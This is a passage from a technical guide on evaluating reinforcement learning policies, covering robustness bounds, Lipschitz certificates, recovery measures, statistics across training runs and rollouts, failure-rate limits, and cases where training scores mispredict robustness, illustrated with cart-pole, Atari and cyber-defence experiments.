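When a search finds no weakness, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak. Let $V_{\text{worst}}$ be the policy's true expected return under the worst disturbance within the stated limits. Any attack gives a value $V_{\text{found}}$ that is at least as high, apart from sampling error. A mathematical proof can give a value $V_{\text{proved}}$ below which the return cannot fall:

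$$V_{\text{proved}}\le V_{\text{worst}}\le V_{\text{found}}$$

If the strongest attack found against a cart-pole policy lowers its return to 420 steps and a proof guarantees at least 150, the true worst case is somewhere between the two. Better attacks or proofs can only narrow that range. An engineer who has tried ten attacks but has no proof knows only the upper bound. Similarly, Wang and colleagues note that an opponent that beats the Go program KataGo gives only a lower bound on how exploitable it is, because a perfect opponent might do better.

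One simple bound limits how far a policy's decision can change when its observation is wrong. A function *f* has a *Lipschitz bound* *L* if its output never changes by more than *L* times the change in its input. Meyer, Berberich and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Generalization in Quantum Reinforcement Learning via Lipschitz Regularization*, apply this to a policy that receives a false observation $s+\varepsilon$ instead of the true state *s*:

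$$\lVert\pi(\cdot|s+\varepsilon)-\pi(\cdot|s)\rVert\le L\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert$$

Suppose the cart-pole policy has *L* = 2 and pushes left with probability 0.9 in some state. An observation error of size 0.05 can then change the two action probabilities together by at most 0.1, measured as a straight-line distance. When one probability falls, the other rises by the same amount, so the probability of pushing left can fall by at most 0.1/√2, or about 0.07, and stays above 0.82. If the policy always takes the likelier action, its choice changes only when that probability falls below 0.5, which requires an error of at least 0.28. The guarantee covers every smaller error, including those no attack has tried. For an error of 1, however, the bound is 2, which is larger than any possible change in the two probabilities, so it is useless.

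Meyer and colleagues use small quantum circuits as policies instead of neural networks, and can calculate *L* from a circuit's trained weights without running any tests. They also train for a small *L* by subtracting from the return a penalty that grows with the weights applied to the observations. They trained 100 cart-pole policies at each of several penalty strengths and ran each policy 100 times at each level of observation noise. A moderate penalty of 0.3 left the nominal return unchanged and gave higher returns than no penalty at every level of noise. A penalty of 0.5 reduced the return when there was little noise. With very strong noise, policies kept the pole up for only about 25 steps, roughly as long as random pushing does.

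These noise tests measured returns, which the proof does not cover because the Lipschitz bound applies only to one decision in one state. A slightly different push moves the cart and pole to a different state, and many small differences can add up until the pole falls. To guarantee a return, or even that the pole stays up, the engineer would also need a model of how the cart and pole respond, as in the Lyapunov proofs of Long and colleagues. A certificate also covers only the errors it assumes, so a bound for errors of up to 0.28 gives no guarantee if the sensor fails completely. *Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

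### Recovery after a disturbance

To measure recovery, the engineer applies a disturbance for a limited time, removes it, and keeps recording. Tjhay and colleagues propose several measures, including the time from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward, the time from that low to the highest reward that follows, and the area between the disturbed and undisturbed reward curves. In one example from the power network, the reward fell for about 190 steps (16 hours) and then rose for about 110 (9 hours). The gradient attack continued throughout, so these times reflect how the agent coped with a lasting disturbance more than how it recovered from a past one.

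Recovery figures can look good because the system failed outright. The trained attacker did by far the most damage to the power network, yet the reward curves under it had the fewest drops per 1,000 steps, possibly because most episodes ended early in a blackout, which left no later rewards to record. For the cart-pole task, the engineer could tip the pole to eight degrees, let go, and count the steps until it stays within one degree of upright for 50 steps in a row. She should then report the share of rollouts in which the pole fell, along with the average recovery time for the rest.

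## Allowing for chance

Suppose an engineer runs one frozen cart-pole policy 1,000 times with a noisy angle sensor, and the pole stays up for 350 steps on average. She knows this policy's average to within a few steps, but almost nothing about the policy the next training run will produce, because all 1,000 rollouts used the same weights.

### What counts as one observation

Each rollout is an independent observation for a claim about one policy, as long as the engineer draws a new starting state and new noise every time. If the claim is about an algorithm, the independent observation is the training run. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and each trained agent to a single animal. Timing one rat in a maze a thousand times would measure that rat precisely but would not show how much rats differ.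 Similarly, a training curve with 200 evaluations is one observation, because all 200 come from the same run.

Splitting the variance into two parts shows how much each kind of repetition helps. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the return of rollout *j* of the policy from run *i*:

$$Y_{ij}=\mu+b_i+e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the algorithm's average over all possible runs, $b_i$ is the amount by which policy *i* is better or worse than that, and $e_{ij}$ is the luck of a single rollout. If $b_i$ has variance $\sigma_b^2$ and $e_{ij}$ has variance $\sigma_w^2$, the average over *n* runs with *m* rollouts each has variance

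$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

Only the second term contains *m*, so more rollouts cannot reduce the first. Suppose the standard deviation is 50 steps between policies from different runs and 100 steps between rollouts of the same policy. The standard error, the square root of the variance above, is the typical error in the estimate of μ.

| Training runs | Rollouts per run | Total rollouts | Standard error (steps) |
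|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 59 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 6 |

With a single run, 100 times as many rollouts barely improve the estimate. They barely improve a prediction of the next run either, since the typical gap between the measured average and the next policy's true average falls only from 77 steps to 71. The engineer couldn't calculate these errors from one run, because a single policy gives no information about $\sigma_b$.

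A common mistake is to train ten policies, run each 100 times, and treat the results as 1,000 independent observations. In this example, that gives a standard error of 3.5 steps instead of 16, so the algorithm's average looks more than four times as certain as it is. The engineer should average the rollouts of each policy and treat the ten averages as her data. Since training usually takes far more computation than testing, it makes sense to train as many policies as the computing budget allows and run each one until $\sigma_w^2/m$ is small compared with $\sigma_b^2$.

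### Comparing algorithms by reliability

Chan and colleagues designed a procedure for comparing the reliability of algorithms across several tasks. They first divide each metric by the algorithm's own range of performance or median return, because variability tends to grow with performance. If two algorithms both have an IQR of 20 between runs, but one improved by 400 points in training and the other by 100, their normalised values are 0.05 and 0.20. They then rank the algorithms within each task. Dividing every algorithm's metric by the same number would not change these rankings.

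Averaging each algorithm's ranks makes it possible to combine tasks with different reward scales, but a narrow lead then counts as much as a large one. Mean ranks also depend on which other algorithms are compared. Suppose algorithm A is steadier than B on one task and less steady on another, so their mean ranks are equal. If a third algorithm, C, is added and ranks between them on the first task and last on the second, A's mean rank becomes 1.5 and B's becomes 2, although neither algorithm has changed.

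Chan and colleagues use the *bootstrap* to estimate how uncertain the mean ranks are. They draw *n* runs at random with replacement from the original *n*, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the ranks. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as a confidence interval. They always resample whole runs. If a metric has one value per run, as dispersion across time does, they can resample those values directly, but they have to recalculate metrics such as dispersion across runs from each new sample.

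They then compare each pair of algorithms with a *permutation test*. If two algorithms behave identically, it makes no difference which one produced which run. The test shuffles the runs between the two algorithms many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference in mean rank at least as large as the real one. On a single task with three runs per algorithm, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10, however large the difference. With five runs each, the minimum is 2/252, or about 0.008. Chan and colleagues shuffle within each of many tasks, which allows far more arrangements and makes the test usable on their Atari data with only five runs per game.

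Comparing five algorithms in pairs takes ten tests. If the algorithms were all identical and the tests independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40 percent. Chan and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false claims among all the differences declared significant. The engineer sorts her *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

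$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k\,\alpha}{m\left(1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1m\right)}$$

She then declares the *k* smallest p-values significant. With ten tests and α = 0.05, a difference that is the only significant one must have a p-value below about 0.0017. If even one false claim would be a serious problem, they recommend the Holm–Bonferroni method, which limits the chance of making any false claims.

### How many runs are enough

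Many studies have only three to ten runs per task. To measure how this affects results, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They scored each run by its average over 100 test episodes, then drew small sets of runs. The median score across games varied so much between sets that the published ranking of two of the algorithms may be backwards. They estimate that a reliable median needs 50 to 100 runs.

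Few laboratories can afford many training runs per task, so "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends methods for analyzing a small number of runs. The first computes confidence intervals by resampling runs separately within each task and then combining the tasks. These intervals are good with about ten runs per task but too narrow with three. The paper also replaces the median with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of all scores, and plots the share of runs that score above each threshold. Combining tasks helps a researcher who compares algorithms on 26 games, but not an engineer who has one machine to control.

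Patterson and colleagues emphasize additional runs more. In one of their examples, a standard algorithm called DQN learns to cross a simple map with puddles, and about 5 percent of its runs end very badly. The chance that ten runs include none of these is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent, and missing them makes the algorithm look better and steadier than it is. In this example, about 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 gave an accurate mean. The researchers conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few.

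Agarwal and colleagues also warn against using the interquartile mean to reduce the number of runs on a single task, because it discards the worst quarter of the scores. Of the ten cart-pole runs, eight scored 500, one scored 450 and one scored 60, so the interquartile mean is a perfect 500, while the ordinary mean is 451. For a claim about robustness, the score of 60 may be the most important result. The threshold plot they recommend would show it.

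Opinions also differ on significance tests. Agarwal and colleagues advise against them because the tests reduce a result to "significant" or "not significant", but the procedure of Chan and colleagues relies on them. Patterson and colleagues prefer a confidence interval for the difference between two algorithms, which also shows whether the difference is big enough to matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style guide, recommends bootstrap intervals but keeps the correction for multiple comparisons. All four agree that a single average needs a measure of uncertainty.

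An interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width as runs accumulate, however much the policies differ, so it doesn't describe the next run. Patterson and colleagues therefore suggest a *tolerance interval*, a range that contains a stated share of all possible runs with a stated confidence. Without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed, the engineer needs 46 runs before the range from her worst to her best score contains 90 percent of all runs with 95 percent confidence.

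*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, concludes that runs beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, although it reports ten. On average over its tasks, the 95 percent interval extended about 90 percent of the mean to either side with two runs, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. This apparent support for smaller experiments does not contradict the advice of Patterson and colleagues, because an interval can stop shrinking before the sample includes a single failed run. *CRAX* also warns that a task can look settled after a few runs when it isn't.

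The number of runs also depends on the size of the difference the engineer wants to detect. For a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ, each algorithm needs about

$$n\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, found a σ of about 5 percentage points in its own experiments. At that level, a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. In the cart-pole example with 100 rollouts per policy, σ is about 51 steps, so detecting a difference of 20 steps would take about 102 runs per algorithm.

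### When nothing has failed

If a policy completes 100 rollouts without dropping the pole, its failure rate may still be well above zero. Let *p* be the probability of failure in one rollout. If the rollouts are independent and *p* is the same in each, the probability of no failures in 100 is $(1-p)^{100}$. The highest failure rate that is compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce it only 5 percent of the time:

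$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.030$$

So the failure rate could be as high as 3 percent. For any large number of rollouts *n* without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so the engineer needs about 30,000 such rollouts to claim a rate below one in 10,000. A single failure in 100 rollouts raises the limit from 3 to about 4.7 percent.

The calculation is wrong when rollouts share a cause of failure. If the engineer records ten sequences of sensor noise and plays each one ten times to a deterministic policy, from the same starting state, she has ten observations instead of 100, and the limit rises to 26 percent. The limit also applies only to conditions drawn in the same way as those in the test, so it doesn't cover conditions chosen by an attacker to make the policy fail.

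The same formula applies to training runs. If ten policies each complete 100 rollouts without a failure, the engineer can't conclude that the next policy will fail in less than 0.3 percent of rollouts. Ten good policies are compatible with an algorithm that produces a bad one 26 percent of the time. She would need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the bad DQN runs that occur 5 percent of the time. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports that none of 50 runs reached the second phase of a task in most test episodes, and gives a 95 percent interval of 0 to 7.1 percent for the probability that a new run would do so. The formula gives an upper limit of 5.8 percent for 50 runs. The paper's limit is higher because its interval is two-sided, which leaves 2.5 percent for error in each direction instead of 5 percent in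 one.

### A test design that separates tuning from testing

A small experiment by Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, follows most of this advice. A motor has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, but a fault sometimes reverses the motor's push. In training, the probability *p* of a reversal was 0.10. Mandal and colleagues compared an ordinary controller with two versions of a robust one, which prepares for the worst case among all environments within a set distance of the training environment. For this fault, the condition is

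$$\frac{(p-0.10)^2}{0.10\times 0.90}\le 0.25$$

which holds for *p* up to 0.25. They also tested higher probabilities, and labelled these as stress tests outside the range that the method assumes.

They chose the hyperparameters with five seeds, fixed them, and then trained with ten new seeds for the results, so settings that were just lucky on the first five could not inflate the reported scores. Patterson and colleagues recommend this two-stage approach as a starting point, but note that the final intervals leave out the uncertainty about whether the tuning found the best settings. As with the choice of a checkpoint, the final test also needs disturbance levels that were not used in the tuning.

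Each trained policy ran for 100 episodes. For a given seed, all methods faced the same starting states and the same random draws for motor faults, so no method had easier episodes than another. Mandal and colleagues averaged each policy's scores over its 100 episodes, then subtracted the ordinary controller's average from the robust one's for each seed. They calculated the confidence interval from the ten resulting differences instead of from 1,000 episodes. At *p* = 0.25, one robust version scored 129 points higher than the ordinary controller, with a 95 percent interval from 95 to 164.

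Pairing makes the comparison more precise when the paired scores tend to rise and fall together. If both methods' scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the difference between them has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs required. Giving both methods the same seed may not produce this correlation. Patterson and colleagues point out that a larger network uses more random numbers to set its initial weights, so two agents with networks of different sizes would face different starting states if each program used one generator for both the agent and the environment. Using separate generators for the agent and the environment solves this problem.

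In the pendulum experiment, all three controllers for each seed shared their first 150,000 training steps, and each then collected another 90,000 of its own. Sharing steps removes much of the random variation from the comparison, but the result applies to a switch to robust training partway through, not to robust training from the start. Each interval applies to only one fault probability, so the chance that at least one misses the true difference is greater than 5 percent.

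### What to report

Readers can judge these measurements only if the engineer states the following:

- For measures within a training run: the number and length of the runs, how often she evaluated the agent and with how many rollouts, whether the scores come from the exploring agent or a frozen copy, and any window, filter or normalisation.
- For differences between runs: what varied from run to run, which seeds she used for tuning, the scores of all runs including failed ones, and an interval based on whole runs.
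- For one frozen policy: how she chose the checkpoint, the number of rollouts, how she drew the starting states and disturbances, and the number of failures with an upper limit on the failure rate.
- For an algorithm's robustness to a disturbance: the number of policies and the number of rollouts per policy as separate figures, the spread of the policies' averages, and which disturbance levels lie outside the training range.
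- For a comparison of methods: the size of the difference with its interval, which random draws the methods shared, the number of comparisons, and any test and correction she used.

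## When the two kinds of measurement disagree

An algorithm can train more reliably than others and still produce less reliable policies. Chan and colleagues found an example when they applied their metrics to five algorithms (REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC) on simulated robots. They tuned each algorithm for the best final performance on each task, trained it 30 times for two million steps, and ran every final policy for 30 rollouts of 1,000 steps.

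SAC and TD3 had about the same median performance, the best of the algorithms tested. During training, SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every metric. After training, both ranked poorly on how much returns varied between rollouts and on how well their worst rollouts performed. An engineer who chose SAC for its steady training would have got policies with high but uneven returns.

Averaging may explain part of this result. Each point on these training curves is a mean over several recent episodes, whereas the metrics for a finished policy are computed from individual rollouts. Suppose a cart-pole policy lasts 300 steps in half of its episodes and 500 in the rest. Its training curve stays close to 400, but the IQR across its rollouts is 200 steps.

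The rankings date from 2019 and depend on the software and settings of that time, so they are a poor guide to choosing between SAC and TD3 today. They also varied between tasks. On HalfCheetah, for example, SAC's runs differed slightly more than those of some other algorithms, although SAC did well on most other robots. The disagreement is also about reliability under nominal conditions, not robustness.

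### Steady training, weak defence

Training can also be steady because the agent has stopped learning. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) extended their experiments with agents that defend simulated computer networks. They compared five reward functions, with 25 training runs per setting and 1,000 test episodes for the final policies. Their separate score counts the computers the attacker holds at the worst moment of each time step, so lower is better. The table gives averages for PPO agents over networks of 2 to 50 computers.

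| Reward per time step | Training: dispersion across time (thousandths) | Test: mean computers lost | Test: mean of the worst 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no computer is lost | 0.11 | 2.69 | 2.87 |
| −1 if every computer is lost | 0.09 | 10.29 | 10.90 |
| Both of the above | 0.08 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| −1 for each computer lost | 2.33 | 6.29 | 6.60 |
| −1 for each computer lost, plus penalties for defensive actions | 2.45 | 6.21 | 6.52 |

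As in the earlier experiments, agents that lost a point only when the whole network fell trained steadily but performed poorly, and here their results were by far the worst. As such an agent improves, the whole network rarely falls, so the reward gives the agent almost nothing to learn from.

The other rewards are harder to compare because their scales differ. In a network of 50 computers, a penalty for each lost computer can vary by 50 points per step, while a reward of +1 for a clean network can vary by only one. Bates and colleagues' formula for dispersion doesn't correct for this, so the difference in scale may account for some of the 20-fold to 30-fold gap in the table. The first two rewards are easier to compare because both vary by one point. Their dispersion is almost the same, but agents trained with one lost nearly four times as many computers as agents trained with the other.

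Bates and colleagues also measured differences between runs, but first subtracted a mean from each run's reward and divided the result by a standard deviation. If these are the mean and standard deviation of the runs themselves, as the formula suggests, halving every difference between runs would leave the measure unchanged. It would then describe the shape of the reward distribution, not how far apart the runs are.

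Bates and colleagues repeated the comparison in MiniCAGE, a more realistic simulator with 13 computers in three connected networks. Agents penalized for the worst outcome, here damage to an important server, trained most steadily but again lost the most computers. The test measures also ranked agents differently from one another. Agents that earned +1 for keeping the attacker out lost fewer computers on average than agents trained on the simulator's standard reward (1.29 compared with 1.41), but more in the worst 5 percent of cases (3.11 compared with 2.02). The attacker also damaged their important server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03. Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards of this kind produce lower-risk policies, but their results from the first simulator support this better than those from MiniCAGE.

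These tests and the training runs used the same rule for whether the attacker or the defender moves first. The tests therefore show how well each reward prepares an agent for familiar conditions, but not how the agent would perform if that rule changed.

### How exploration lowers the training score

A policy can also perform better than its training score, because a learning agent makes random moves that the finished policy will not make. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give a well-known example, called cliff walking, in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. An agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary move and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start.

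Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action *a* in state *s*, and both usually choose the action with the highest estimate. After a move that earns reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, they adjust the estimate towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

In the Sarsa target, *a′* is the action the agent takes next, which is sometimes random. Sarsa therefore learns that squares beside the cliff are dangerous for an agent that explores, and takes a safe path along the top row. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best next action instead, so it learns the shortest path, along the edge. Without random moves, the edge path takes 13 moves and returns −13, while the safe path takes 17 and returns −17.

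Suppose 10 percent of moves are random, with four equally likely directions. Wherever one direction leads over the cliff, the agent then has a 2.5 percent chance of falling. The edge path has eleven such moves: one from the starting square and ten along the edge. The safe path has only the move from the starting square. The chance of a fall during one attempt to cross is therefore

$$\text{Edge: } 1-0.975^{11}\approx 0.24\qquad\text{Safe: } 1-0.975=0.025$$

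This calculation ignores detours, which are random moves that take the agent off its path without a fall. Because the agent starts again after each fall, it falls about 0.32 times per completed episode on the edge path and 0.026 times on the safe path. Counting only the penalties and the moves of the successful crossing gives average returns of about −45 and −20. Q-learning, which learns the edge path, therefore has lower returns during training but a better final policy, provided the random moves stop when training ends.

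If random moves continue after training, the training score is the better guide. A robot on a slippery floor, for example, may sometimes move in the wrong direction after it has finished learning. The exploring agent's score is also a test of robustness to random moves, at the rate the engineer chose for exploration. By the same simplified arithmetic, the edge path is better only if fewer than about 1.6 percent of moves are random, so it is worth repeating the test on both frozen policies at the rate of slipping she expects in service.

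A theorem about a simpler kind of problem shows that good performance during learning can conflict with a good final choice. In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards, and its choices have no effect on what happens later. After *n* trials, it recommends one option. Let μ* be the best average reward, $I_t$ the option it tries at time *t*, and $J_n$ the option it recommends:

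$$R_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\mu^*-\mu_{I_t})\qquad r_n=\mu^*-\mu_{J_n}$$

The *cumulative regret* $R_n$ is what the learner loses during the trials, and the *simple regret* $r_n$ is what it loses per use of its final recommendation. In *Pure Exploration in Multi-armed Bandits Problems* (2009), Sébastien Bubeck, Rémi Munos and Gilles Stoltz considered options that either pay 1 or pay nothing. Suppose a strategy keeps its expected cumulative regret below a constant times $\varepsilon(n)$ in every such problem. Then for any three or more different options, none of which always pays, there is an order in which to present them that gives

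$$\mathbb{E}[r_n]\ge\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)}$$

Here Δ is the gap between the two best options, and *D* is a constant that depends on the options. A tighter guarantee on the loss during learning raises this lower limit on the loss afterwards. If cumulative regret grows only as the logarithm of *n*, simple regret can't shrink faster than a power of *n*. A learner that tries every option equally often has a simple regret that shrinks exponentially, but it loses reward at the same rate throughout the trials.

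For example, an engineer wants to choose among three controllers, one that succeeds in 90 percent of trials and two that succeed in 80 percent. If she tries each inferior controller 10 times, she loses only about 2 successes on average compared with using the best one, but each inferior controller has a 38 percent chance of succeeding at least 9 times. If she tries each of them 100 times, the chance that it succeeds at least 90 times falls below 1 percent, but she loses about 20 successes. The theorem concerns performance under unchanged conditions, so it does not show that training performance conflicts with robustness.

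### Poor scores in noisy training

A disturbance during training can lower the score in the same way that exploration does. In *Robustness of quantum reinforcement learning under hardware errors*, Skolik, Mangini and colleagues (2022) trained agents that used small quantum circuits instead of neural networks on the cart-pole task. Quantum hardware can set a circuit's parameters slightly wrong, so they added random errors to the parameters whenever an agent used its circuit. They trained ten Q-learning agents at each of several error sizes and counted the task as solved at an average of 195 steps.

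Skolik and colleagues found that agents trained with errors that had a standard deviation of 0.1 learned the task. With larger errors, from 0.15 to 0.2, no group averaged more than 125 steps in training. But when the researchers tested the same agents without errors, even those trained with the larger errors came close to the best possible score. Agents trained without errors did worst in tests with errors.

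A Q-learning agent chooses the push with the higher estimated value, so only the order of the estimates matters, not their exact size. The errors inflated the estimates, but plots of the estimates had much the same shape as those of agents trained without errors. So the two measurements disagreed because the agents had learned which push was better, but the errors sometimes made them choose the other one during training.

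Whether the low training score matters depends on the hardware. If the final machine has smaller errors than the training machine, the score understates how well the agent will perform. If the errors stay the same, the score of 125 is closer to what users will get than the excellent result without errors. Testing each frozen agent with and without the errors shows how much of its poor performance comes from the errors in its circuit and how much from what it failed to learn.

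### High reward without a margin for error

Even when training reaches the best possible reward, the resulting controller can be extremely fragile. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with an example that the control theorist John Doyle published in 1978. The system has two state variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the controller receives a noisy measurement of only $x_1$. Left alone, the system moves away from its target at a rate of more than 10 percent per step. The reward penalises deviations and, much less heavily, the size of the command *u*:

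$$r=-\left(1000\,(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2\right)$$

Control theory gives the exact optimal controller for this problem. To measure its robustness, Venkataraman and Seiler calculated its *gain margin*, the range of motor strengths at which the system stays stable. The motor must deliver between 98.02 and 100.07 percent of the force the controller was designed for, and a real motor is unlikely to stay within that range for long.

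Next, they used reinforcement learning to search for a controller from 30,000 random starting points. They calculated each controller's average reward exactly, so noise in the scores did not affect the outcome. The best controller had a cost about 8 percent above the optimum and stayed stable between 96.3 and 101.1 percent of the expected motor strength. With more training, its reward would approach the optimum, and its stability margin would shrink towards that of the optimal controller. A smooth training curve with a high final reward would be accurate, but the reward does not measure how the controller behaves when the motor's strength changes.

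Their other example, a simplified flexible aircraft, shows how much policies with similar rewards can differ in robustness. In 25 repetitions of the whole search, the best controllers had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, compared with an optimum of 0.0072. Venkataraman and Seiler compared their robustness using the *disk margin*, which allows for changes in both strength and timing. The most fragile controller could tolerate changes in motor strength of about 1.3 percent, while the most robust could tolerate strengths from 76 to 131 percent of the expected value. Measuring only the variation in reward between runs would not have revealed this difference.

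To widen the margins, Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the controller's commands during training by random factors that varied by up to 40 percent in either direction. Larger variations gave wider margins but lower rewards. In Doyle's example, stronger random pushes on the system made the margins even narrower. A change in motor strength alters how the system responds to each correction, which an outside push does not do. An engineer who is worried about motor strength therefore has to vary it in training rather than add noise in general.

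### Equal scores, different actions

Policies with equally good scores may still behave differently when something changes. In *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) studied how similarly agents act when their training differs only in incidental details, such as the random seed. They trained eleven agents with each of eight algorithms on three Atari games. They then took 30 game states from one agent's play and altered each in dozens of ways. In Space Invaders, for instance, they removed enemies or moved the shields that protect the player.

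They compared the actions of the other ten agents in every original and altered state:

$$R=1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}}{\log_2 N}$$

*N* is the number of agents, here ten, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much probability distributions differ. If all agents choose the same action, JSD is 0 and *R* is 1. Avery and colleagues call this property *interventional robustness*, but it describes how much the results of training vary, not whether performance holds up. For example, two agents can lower *R* by dodging a shot in opposite directions, even if both survive.

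*R* values are hard to compare between games with different numbers of actions, because *R* can fall lower when there are more possible actions. If five of ten cart-pole agents push left and five push right, they disagree as much as they can, but JSD is only 1 bit and *R* is still 0.70. For policies that choose actions at random, Avery and colleagues draw one action from each agent at a time and average the results. Ten identical but random agents can therefore score below 1, which may make some algorithms look less consistent than they are.

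How well agents played did not strongly predict how similarly they acted. In Space Invaders, agents trained with the Rainbow algorithm played well and acted alike after 10 million frames. DQN agents played well but acted differently from one another, while VQN agents played badly and acted alike. Some algorithms were most consistent early in training, because their agents had learned so little that they kept choosing the same default action.

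Such differences matter most when a company plans to retrain its system. Avery and colleagues give the example of turn-signal software that relies on a self-driving agent's usual behavior. If a new version of the agent drives equally well but reacts differently to a stop sign, the signals may be wrong.

### When training results predict robustness

Early in training, reward and robustness often improve together. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tracked both while PPO trained a simulated two-legged walker. Both measures rose at first, presumably because a robot that can't walk under normal conditions can't walk under noise either. Later the policy overfitted, adapting too closely to the training environment.

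Zhao and colleagues also asked whether the training return of a finished policy predicts its robustness. They compared seven versions of PPO on five robots and added up each policy's test returns over a range of disturbance strengths. A positive correlation in the table means that versions with higher training returns were more robust.

| Simulated robot | Sensor noise | Action noise | Physics varying at every step | Physics changed for whole episodes |
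|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | −0.76 | −0.72 | −0.46 | −0.42 |
| One-legged hopper | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Running cheetah | −0.95 | −0.84 | −0.05 | −0.48 |
| Pole on a cart | −0.13 | −0.58 | −0.67 | −0.63 |
| Double pole on a cart | −0.03 | −0.73 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Eighteen of the 20 correlations are negative, and Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing by training return will often pick the least robust algorithm. But only three of the correlations differ from zero at the 5 percent level, which with seven versions requires a value beyond about ±0.75. The 20 values also aren't independent, because the same training returns appear in all four columns of a row. The results are reason to doubt that a higher training return means a more robust policy, but they don't establish that it usually means a less robust one.

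Some of the negative correlation may arise because several changes that Zhao and colleagues studied, such as adversarial noise and varied physics, deliberately make training harder. Their tests on the walker show how this can lower the training return while improving robustness. The average training return was 3,129 without noise and 1,424 with noisy sensors. But when they tested the final policies under that same noise, those trained with it averaged 3,036 and the others 2,522, so choosing by training return alone would have meant picking the less robust policies.

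Another experiment produced the same pattern. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024), an adversary interfered with the agent's actions during training. This lowered the agent's return, but the resulting policies coped better with changed physics. Adapting the strength of the interference during training reduced the loss of return.

An agent that earns a low return in difficult training may simply have learned less, so the low return is not reliable evidence of robustness. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), controllers trained with little or no added disturbance almost always did better in noisy tests than those trained with more. Heavy noise in training helped slightly when the test noise was also heavy, but this advantage shrank as training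 continued.

In their student project, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor*, Javeed and López Jiménez (2023) similarly found no benefit from training a small drone with simulated wind. In some of their tests, however, the wind pushed the drone towards its target and raised its reward, so these tests hardly measured how well the drone resisted a disturbance.

A policy may also learn to withstand disturbances that nobody deliberately added. *DeepMimic* (2018) describes simulated human figures that learned to imitate recorded movements without being pushed during training. The researchers then pushed each figure at the pelvis for 0.2 seconds, increasing the force until it fell. A running figure withstood 720 newtons from behind and 300 from the side. The researchers suspect that much of this robustness came from the random actions of exploration, which regularly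 knocked the figures slightly off balance. They did not test this explanation, but an engineer could by training with different amounts of exploration and repeating the pushes.

Zhao and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that agents with better nominal performance also cope better with mild disturbances. Both results could hold if the studies compared agents with different ranges of skill. If a comparison includes agents that have barely learned the task, performance will predict robustness, since the worst agents fail in every condition. If all the agents are competent, differences in reward may predict robustness poorly, and higher reward may even go with lower robustness.

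Zhao and colleagues examined the level of training return but did not test whether steady training curves or similar results across runs predict robustness. An engineer with several trained policies can check any of these links on her own task by recording the training measure for each run, testing each final policy under the disturbance she expects, and plotting one against the other. With ten runs, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.63 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. Even a strong correlation would apply only to that disturbance and to runs of the same kind.

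### Choosing the next test

Before looking for a cause, the engineer should check that the disagreement is larger than chance would explain. She should then run the frozen policy under nominal conditions, which removes both the exploration and the disturbance. If the policy does badly, it has not learned the task, and its results under disturbance are weak evidence about its robustness.

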